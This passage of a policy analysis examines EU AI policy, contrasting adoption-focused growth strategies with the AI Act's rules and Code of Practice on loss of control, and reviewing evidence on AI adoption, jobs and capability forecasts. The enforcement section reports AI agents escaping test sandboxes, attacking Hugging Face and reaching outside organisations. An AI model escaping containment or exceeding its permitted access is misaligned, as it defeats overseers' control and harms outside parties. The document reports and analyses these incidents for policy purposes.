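The critics had a strong case against the Commission's sources, who were three executives with similar interests, so their agreement was weak confirmation. An official who plans public spending should look for evidence from sources with less to gain, such as independent tests of AI models or surveys of researchers. Company heads' views are still worth hearing, because they see models before release and know things that outsiders don't.

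These businesspeople's commercial interests do not settle whether they were right. Someone with no stake in Siemens might have given the same advice on adoption as Snabe. But in both cases the Commission relied heavily on businesspeople for its view of AI, and its critics reasonably asked for more independent expertise.

The letter also set the standard of evidence too high. Nobody can formally prove what a technology will be able to do next year. If officials accepted only forecasts with such proof, they would have to reject the prediction that AI will spread slowly as well as the prediction that AGI is near.

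Von der Leyen did not define what she meant by approaching human reasoning, so whether her forecast came true depends on the definition used. It has held up better than the letter in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI has closed less of the gap with humans in doing ordinary work reliably. The Commission seems to have made a fairly good forecast from poor sources, but that is no reason to trust its next forecast if it is made the same way.

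### The complaint that Brussels believes too much

Some critics think European officials accept claims about AGI too readily. Kris Shrishak, a technologist at ICCL who signed the letter, had objected to the Commission's language even before the budget speech. In *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, published the day after the plan itself, Shrishak (2025) accused the Commission of "wholesale acceptance" of the claim that the next models would bring a leap towards AGI. He traced terms such as "frontier models" to the companies that sell such models. He also thought the plan copied those companies' strategy of training huge general models and then keeping customers dependent on their cloud services. An alternative would be smaller systems trained on less but better data for a particular task.

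PISM, a Polish research institute, also took the plan's AGI language seriously. In *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), it inferred that the Commission saw the EU as a potential leader in the race to AGI, but it doubted that the plan would do much for competitiveness.

A week after the letter, Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who researches AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, widened the criticism. Besides von der Leyen, they cited Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who had said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, the quality that used to make us unique. They objected to the "AI first" policy in Apply AI because it encourages organisations to consider AI whether or not it has any merit for the task. They also warned of the physical burden of tripling Europe's data centre capacity. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity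 in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin area in 2023.

Bieker and Nolan argue in *European AI FOMO* that a fear of missing out on AI has become one of the main forces behind the Commission's agenda, and that the Commission is sacrificing existing digital rules as a result.

Shrishak and Birhane are right that the Commission repeated claims about AGI without showing independent evidence for them. They are less convincing when they present these claims as the reason for its policies, because most of the measures they dislike make sense without any belief in AGI. A government that saw AI as an ordinary technology, as useful as electricity, might also want more data centres, a chatbot for its staff and a rule telling departments to consider AI first. Their evidence shows that the Commission is enthusiastic about AI, but not that it expects machines to match people at most work.

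Distrust may still have affected what officials are willing to say. Von der Leyen's one sentence led to an information request, a public letter and a demand for a retraction, whereas promising better cancer screening carries little risk of any of these. The AI passage in the official summary of her September 2026 address does not mention AGI, which could reflect new caution, but she might have left it out for many other reasons. Scepticism is clearer at the national level. A French commission rejected the idea that AI would automatically accelerate growth, a Dutch council warned against exaggerated hopes, and both gave their reasons.

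In 2025 the Commission used the prospect of much more capable AI to support requests for money. It brought up AGI in its strategies to argue for larger data centres, investment funds and a programme to build European models, and von der Leyen brought up human reasoning to argue for a more flexible budget. This record fits neither firm belief in AGI nor firm distrust of it. Officials can use a forecast in this way without believing it very strongly or asking what it would mean for wages or taxes. That may be why the Commission backed away from the prediction so readily once scientists challenged it.

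## The exception in EU law and safety policy

In November 2025 the Commission denied that it was predicting human-level AI. For three months, EU law had already required the makers of the most capable models to study how those models might cause large-scale harm. A code endorsed by the Commission also asked them to consider whether people might lose control of the models. EU safety law therefore deals with extreme capabilities much more directly than EU growth strategy does, but only in a small part of the AI Act.

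### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most of the AI Act sorts AI by its use. It bans a few practices, such as unfair scoring that threatens people's rights. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are legal if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. Chatbot providers must make sure users are told they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no new duties for most other software.

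This approach comes from product safety law, under which a maker of lifts or toys checks its product against common standards before selling it. The Act is also partly an adoption policy. Its purposes include promoting AI innovation and uptake, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Sorting AI systems by use, as the Commission's 2020 White Paper also did, works badly when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that can find and exploit security flaws is dangerous whether its maker sells it for programming or for homework. The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no rules for such models. Parliament and Council added them later, and the final version took shape after the release of ChatGPT. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and wanted codes of conduct instead.

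The added rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). Suppose an advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. One chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold, but the 100,000 chips of a planned European gigafactory would need about three days. The Commission's growth strategy would help pay for these chips, which could train two models a week that the Act presumes carry systemic risk.

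Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, but it has to convince the Commission.

Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

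The Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, mention models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent". No adoption plan discussed so far raises these concerns. The Act never mentions AGI or superintelligence, however.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

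The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, but signatories must look for signs of it.

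A signatory first defines risk levels, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decides which safeguards each level requires. It then tests the model against these levels and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

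The AI Office therefore receives companies' forecasts of AI capabilities, along with the reasons for them. The companies have a commercial interest in what they forecast, but a company that has to justify its forecast to a regulator has more reason to be careful than an executive giving an interview.

Much of the Code is also consistent with the view of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits and incident reporting, so an official could enforce these duties without expecting superintelligence. The loss-of-control provisions and the capability forecasts are the main evidence that EU law treats extreme capability as a serious possibility.

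### What the digital omnibus delayed

The digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, postponed much of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models alone.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
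| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content that shows people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The EU is enforcing the exception before the main part of the law. In December 2026, a company that trains a frontier model must examine whether people could lose control of it, but the high-risk rules that cover hiring software will not apply for another year.

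This probably doesn't mean lawmakers were now more worried about loss of control than about unfair hiring. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and European manufacturers had lobbied for relief. The rules for frontier models affect only a few companies, most of them American.

### The first test of the rules

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

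In July, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI's agents broke out of security test environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained access to outside organisations.

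The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

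OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed questions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

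In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. It had not opened a formal investigation, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it could do so in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that existing rules were perfectly adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt this because the AI Act exempts companies' research and testing before a model goes on the market. Commission officials reply that the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab, Faisal reports.

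The officials' reading is sensible as policy, but a court might not accept it. If a court rejected it, EU law would cover a model on sale in Europe but not the same model while its maker was testing it, which may be when it is hardest to control. A company that used a very capable model only for its own research might never need to put it on the market. The exemption may help Anthropic less than OpenAI's critics and defenders assume, because only one of the three Anthropic models involved was internal and unreleased, but that depends on when the tests took place.

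Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in September that the Commission was too slow to enforce the law, citing the attacks (Stanciuc). His criticism was somewhat harsh, because the AI Office had held its powers for less than two months. Lawmakers had chosen to let the duties apply for a year before anyone could enforce them, and EU competition cases often take years.

Voss has a stronger case if the delay is compared with the speed of the technology. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can create the means to exploit software flaws in minutes or hours. Five months after the July escapes, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers.

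### After the September pledge

Von der Leyen based her promise to bring the frontier labs together on the companies' own warnings. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies had called for a slowdown on "self-recursive models", apparently meaning models that help to improve themselves. The phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published four days earlier. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026).

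The president of the Commission had also relied on company heads for her 2025 forecast about human reasoning. Their testimony was somewhat more credible this time because they were arguing against the speed that attracts investors, although a leading company can also gain if its rivals slow down. She has thus publicly taken seriously a development that Narayanan and Kapoor admit would weaken the case for treating AI as normal.

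She gave no date for the discussion and named no companies, and it is unclear whether it has taken place. Other follow-up included the EU leaders' first AI summit, held in Dublin on 13 November, where Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave briefings (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (B.T., 2026) reports that when von der Leyen arrived, she spoke about using data from Europe's strong manufacturing industry to create growth.

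The EU also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections, hoping a weakened President Trump would make one more likely. Uuk reports that von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

The Commission needs this diplomacy because the AI Act lets it stop a company from selling a dangerous model in Europe, but gives it no power to slow down research at a laboratory in California.

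### Advice on an "exceptional technology"

On 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they call AI "an exceptional technology", nearly the opposite of a normal one, because of how fast it is developing and how it affects all aspects of life.

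The advisers argue that traditional safeguards no longer suffice. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act fully and resist pressure to weaken existing laws. Lower-risk uses could advance quickly, but systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate models independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

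Human oversight can mean very little in practice. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American nonprofit, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has forty minutes to check an AI system's ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds per person. Narayanan and Kapoor reject human approval of every decision for much the same reason.

The advisers don't mention AGI or superintelligence as something to plan for in the statement's abstract or its four main recommendations. They treat very capable AI as a safety problem to solve before anyone deploys a system. Their recommendations include more testing for some systems, but no advice for finance ministers on jobs and taxes if those systems pass.

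### How both policies fit in one Commission

Different officials do much of the work on AI safety and on economic policy. The AI Office has separate units for safety and for innovation, and another department makes the Commission's economic forecasts. But Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen speaks for both policies. When she presented Apply AI in October 2025, she promised companies "huge jumps in productivity" (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). A year later, she explained what the AI Office had asked the labs about security.

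They meet at lower levels too. On 18 November the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, heard from Snabe about industrial AI and from an author of the independent strategy for transformative AI. Two days earlier, according to Uuk, the AI Office had briefed another advisory body on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The people who work on adoption have therefore probably heard of the other possibilities.

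A safety regulator, however, looks for harm and makes companies pay to prevent it, while an official writing a growth strategy looks for gains and has to show results, such as more firms using AI. The EU can easily ask a laboratory to study loss of control, but a plan for falling wages would involve ministers in arguments about taxes and benefits.

Regulators and budget forecasters also normally use different standards of proof. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that AI will cut wage tax revenue by 30% within five years. A regulator would act on a 10% chance of comparable harm from a model. A budget forecaster who reports only the most likely outcome would predict no loss, even though the expected loss is 3% of that revenue.

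Economic officials can work with unlikely scenarios. European authorities regularly test whether banks would survive a recession much worse than their forecasts, and nobody takes this as a prediction of a recession. They could test how AGI would affect tax revenue and unemployment insurance in the same way.

### Risks that neither policy covers

Neither safety law nor the growth strategies cover the case in which AGI works as its makers intended. Safety law is mainly about AI that people misuse or that does something its makers did not intend. A model that followed every lawful instruction and never escaped could meet the Code's requirements and still do most office work for less than the minimum wage. Mass unemployment is not among the Code's four named risks, and the growth strategies offer little to address it beyond monitoring and retraining.

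Finance and labour ministries could also use the forecasts that companies give the AI Office. The details may contain trade secrets, but a short summary of when several companies expect much more capable models would help someone plan a pension reform. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to write such a summary.

Successful adoption could make safety law harder to enforce. The Commission can easily recall a model that few organisations depend on. But if most German hospitals used the same model to write their records, as Germany's adoption targets make possible, the Commission might hesitate to withdraw it, even with good reason, unless the hospitals had a replacement ready.

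## How the assumptions hold up against the evidence

European plans assume that the use of AI spreads slowly, that its effects on jobs and output are gradual, that its capabilities advance predictably, and that a country gains about as much from using AI well as from building it. Von der Leyen came close to stating the last of these in September, while officials mostly leave the others implicit in their targets and dates. If AI does change things slowly enough, a hospital that depends on one model has time to find another supplier, and a government has time to retrain workers.

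Any of these assumptions can be wrong while the others hold. For example, every office could use AI within three years without unemployment rising, or a laboratory could build a far more capable model while most firms were still trying out the old one.

### How fast use spreads

Business surveys give the best evidence that AI spreads slowly. Only 25.0% of US establishments use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, but growth in use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

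Workers have taken up AI much faster than American factories took up electric motors. In the ECB's monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Electric motors took about twenty years, from roughly 1900 to 1920, to go from supplying 5% of the factories' machine power to supplying half.

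That comparison favours AI, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may count as a user, whereas an electric motor drove its machine all day. On stricter measures, 44% of euro area workers use AI at least weekly and about 18% daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The questions differ from those in the European surveys, but European workers don't seem to be far behind American ones. In December the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned Europe against repeating the 1990s and 2000s, when it was slow to adopt digital technology at scale (Stanciuc 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). So far its workers are not repeating that delay,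 and almost 90% of the big banks under ECB supervision already use generative AI.

People have also underestimated how fast AI would spread around them. Euro area workers now expect 46% of people in their sector to use it within five years, up from 34% a year ago, Business Quarter reports. But 52% of workers in the same ECB survey programme already use it. Some respondents may be thinking only of regular use, and others may not know how many of their colleagues use AI. Adoption among American businesses is also above what they predicted six months earlier, but by only 2.3 percentage points.

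The AI companies' own figures show even faster growth. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

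Customers pay so much for AI even though most companies see no effect on profit, probably because a few occupations account for much of the spending. In the ECB's survey, people who use AI to write or debug code save almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers use it for this. Many more use it to look things up or edit text, which saves much less time. A software company might spend thousands of euros per programmer on AI agents while an accountancy firm pays for a few chatbot subscriptions.

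The assumption of slow spread is therefore wrong about first use but right, so far, about deeper use. More users alone would not change this conclusion, but companies handing whole processes over to AI would. That shift should raise McKinsey's figure from 37% to well over half within a year or two, with a similar jump in daily use.

### Jobs and output

European employers have not cut jobs on a noticeable scale because of AI. In March 2026, two ECB economists examined a survey of 5,000 euro area firms and found that AI use had so far gone together with more hiring overall (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Firms that used AI mainly to reduce labour costs did hire less and lay off more, but only 15% of AI-using firms gave lower labour costs as a motive (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The overall link with hiring may partly exist because growing companies have more money for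 new software and also take on more staff.

The evidence on productivity is mixed. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro area firms that found no significant overall difference in productivity between AI users and non-users, though technology firms that used AI were more likely to report gains. A European Investment Bank study of more than 12,000 firms found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without harming employment, according to a summary by NeuronFeed.

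Workers report larger savings. The median AI user in the ECB's survey reports saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, so the ECB's economists estimate the saving across the economy at about 3.8% of hours. If workers had spent all that time on equally valuable work, output per hour would be about 4% higher than without AI.

The official statistics show no such jump. In 2025 output per hour rose by over 2% in the United States but hardly at all in the eurozone, according to IPE's *Macro brief*. Either most of the saved time is not turning into extra output, or workers overestimate how much they save, or something else is holding productivity down. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that the ECB's economists think the gains may already be partly visible, because eurozone productivity has been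 improving for several quarters. That is possible, but productivity also tends to improve in an ordinary recovery, when firms sell more before they hire.

American data show more strain. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment was still only 4.0%. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

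The count of announced job cuts leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so the true effect is probably larger. In June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. The count also depends on what companies choose to announce. Lichtenberg reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May but only 1,265 in October. This thirtyfold drop in five months does not reflect a fall in AI's ability to replace people, so such announcements are a poor measure of what AI can do.

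AI has created work too. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished. Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and has had a small part in the boom.

The job losses are easiest to see in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman warned in an October memo that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Beginners may be worst affected. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level. Dismissing permanent staff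 is often slower and costlier in Europe than in America, so European firms may adjust mainly by hiring fewer beginners. A labour ministry that watches only redundancies would notice this late, because nobody is laid off.

Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman economist Joseph Briggs (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), which is a reason to expect a sudden change after a quiet period. Managers can put off unpopular cuts while business is good, but in a recession the cuts become more necessary and easier to justify. Goldman expects little hiring and little firing through 2027, and a larger impact from AI in later years (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). If one in 11 of the euro area's roughly 170 million workers lost their jobs, about 15 million people would need new ones.

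Many European countries also have short-time work schemes, under which the state pays part of workers' wages when a firm cuts their hours in a slump. Germany used its scheme, Kurzarbeit, successfully in 2009 and 2020. It works well if demand for the same workers returns. If firms used the slump to automate the work instead, the scheme would delay the layoffs at public expense and make them harder to see in the statistics.

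AI could even help to cause the recession. Stanciuc reports that euro area firms are putting around 10% of their investment into AI this year, and that AI-related borrowing accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in bank lending to businesses. If disappointing returns made investors lose faith in AI and stop spending, other companies might still finally use it to replace staff during the resulting slump.

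The assumption that AI will affect jobs and output gradually has more support than the other three. But it has not yet been tested against the current generation of AI in a serious recession. It would be wrong if employment in occupations exposed to AI fell sharply in the next serious recession and stayed low after output recovered. Officials could watch for this with data they already collect, by occupation and age.

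### Forecasts of what AI can do

European timetables also depend on knowing roughly what AI will be able to do. When Germany sets a milestone for 2029, or the Commission plans for data centres to meet demand by 2035, officials need some idea of what machines and workers will be doing by then. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on such forecasts, because they expect organisations to adapt slowly however fast the models improve.

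Mathematics has been the biggest surprise. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of problems hard enough to occupy research mathematicians. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Scores like these can exaggerate a change. If most problems on a test are about equally hard, a model just below that level will fail nearly all of them and a slightly better one will solve nearly all of them. AI's results on open problems are stronger evidence, because the problems had no known solutions. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. Todd says formal validation of the solution could take several years. AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems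 by October, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

Few people predicted this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd lists that forecast among many others from the past two years, including his own from a forecasting panel in August 2025.

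| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
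| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| No large effect on GDP or employment by now | Todd and most others | No large effect |

The hours in the third row refer to how long a skilled person would need for the task. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done pretty well by expecting what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

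Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. But readers can check most of the outcomes, and he counts his own errors, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

One of his mistakes, and an easy one to make, was not fully appreciating that a rise in a score from 10% to 20% can represent the same progress as a rise from 2% to 4%. Suppose a score doubles every six months, from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80%. A forecaster who saw the first rise and added five points every six months would predict 25% for the date when the model reached 80%.

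Other results make AI look more predictable. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with what happened that year. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research engineering, but they were too low by about 13 points for simple computer tasks and 20 points for a hacking test. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, whereas a government strategy usually covers five years or more.

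Some forecasters have also expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on measurable goals was running at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). At 65%, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. The scenario was too fast, but it was more accurate than the expectations of most people who dismissed it.

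Work has changed most at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's case studies in August suggested, however, that it could not yet carry out open-ended research alone. These companies are unusually well placed to use AI because their staff understand the models, they have few old systems to protect, and computers can test much of their work.

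Most other work is harder to check. In an ECB survey from June 2026, 56% of workers who used AI said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing AI output, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026).

An analyst might need ten hours for a report, with six to research and draft it and four to talk to the client and check the figures. If AI cuts the research and drafting to one hour but adds two hours of checking for mistakes, the report takes seven hours, a useful but modest saving. A model that drafted twice as fast would save another half hour, while one reliable enough to need no extra checking would save two hours. If the client still wants only one report a month, the analyst may not produce anything more in the time saved.

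A mathematical proof avoids most of these problems because it needs no client meeting and a computer program can check a formal version line by line. AI can therefore solve a famous mathematical problem years before it changes an insurance office, and the proofs are little help in predicting when the office will change. They do show that progress can be much faster than experts expect in a field without the usual obstacles. Better reliability would remove some of those obstacles in other fields.

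The assumption that AI progress is predictable fails as a basis for long-term plans. Experts have mostly underestimated that progress, so an official who relies on their median forecast will probably act too late. If AI fell short of expert forecasts as often as it exceeded them for two or three years, that would be a good reason to trust such plans again.

### Whether users gain as much as makers

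Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best historical case for Europe's emphasis on adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology matters more to its rise than whether it dominates new industries, which is the common explanation. A general-purpose technology is one with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity or computing.

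In ChinaTalk's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution to the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation through the entire economy, which put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. Many people instead associate Britain's rise with cotton mills, a new industry that grew very quickly. He explains America's rise in the late nineteenth century in a similar way. Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States had more mechanical engineers and used machine tools more widely.

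Ding's most recent case is Japan. In the 1980s it excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. A review of Ding's book from the Foundation for American Innovation explains that it did not because the United States was better at using computers across its workforce. America had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists who could adapt computers to the needs of ordinary firms. Ding calls this "skill infrastructure", and it is the main mechanism in his theory.

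Ding's theory gives Europe a good reason to train people and help small firms, but it doesn't predict that Europe will win. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI, because its specialists work throughout the economy. His historical winners were also strong producers of the technology they spread. Britain made its own iron machines and America made its own computers, so these cases don't show that a region can prosper equally well by importing nearly all its most important technology.

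For now, users seem to keep much of the benefit of AI. Euro area employers spend more than €7 trillion a year on wages and social contributions, including over €250 billion for the 3.8% of working time that AI appears to save. That is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic earn worldwide. The comparison is rough, because much of the saved time produces no extra output and other companies also sell AI, but it does not suggest that AI makers are taking most of the value.

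In Ding's historical cases, new machines took over particular tasks, but each country still needed people for most of its work, including installing and adapting the machines. That need might not last. If AI could replace labour in general, it could also do the job of the engineers who make up a country's skill infrastructure. Computing power would then be much scarcer than skill, and the United States hosts around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity.

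General replacement would also mean that what benefits a firm may not benefit its country. Suppose a Spanish company pays €1 million a year in wages, then replaces those workers with an American AI service for €300,000. The company gains €700,000 and, by the Commission's usual measure, would be a successful adopter. If the workers find jobs that pay as well, Spain gains €700,000 too. If they find no work, Spain loses €1 million in wages and gains €700,000 in profit, so it is €300,000 poorer, and its government loses the taxes and contributions on those wages.

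How much of the gain goes to suppliers depends on competition. James Watt's firm let customers use its steam engine in return for a third of what they saved on coal. After his patent expired in 1800, other firms could build the engine freely. A company with a far better AI model than anyone else's could demand much more than a third. This is unlikely at present, because rivals catch up within months and some give their models away. The industry is also investing more than $1 trillion in 2026, so its owners will eventually have to charge users much more in total or accept poor returns. Railway investors often had poor returns, but the public could still use the railways they had funded.

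Competition would weaken if AI greatly sped up its own development. If a rival is always six months behind the leader, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable when it doubles every two months. The leader might also keep its best model for its own research, as the leading companies already do for a while, and countries could not adopt that model unless the leader agreed to sell it to them.

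Ding's argument therefore supports European policy under present conditions, in which people still do most of the work and several suppliers compete. It gives much less support to a policy meant to hold if AI becomes transformative, because those conditions would then change. It would be a clear warning if the best models' lead over the cheapest alternatives grew from a few months to a year or more, especially if suppliers began to base their prices on the wages of the workers their models replaced.

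## What the framing does to European readiness

Readiness means having the information, access, capacity and plans that a government would need if transformative AI arrived soon. Expectations about AI affect all four through ordinary administration. For example, the EU's Digital Decade programme sets targets for 2030, including one for 75% of firms to use cloud, data or AI. The Commission measures progress against these targets every year and recommends measures where progress is too slow. Each government responds in a national roadmap, with updates due in December 2026. Each country gets only about five priority recommendations, according to the Commission, so there is little room for subjects without a target.

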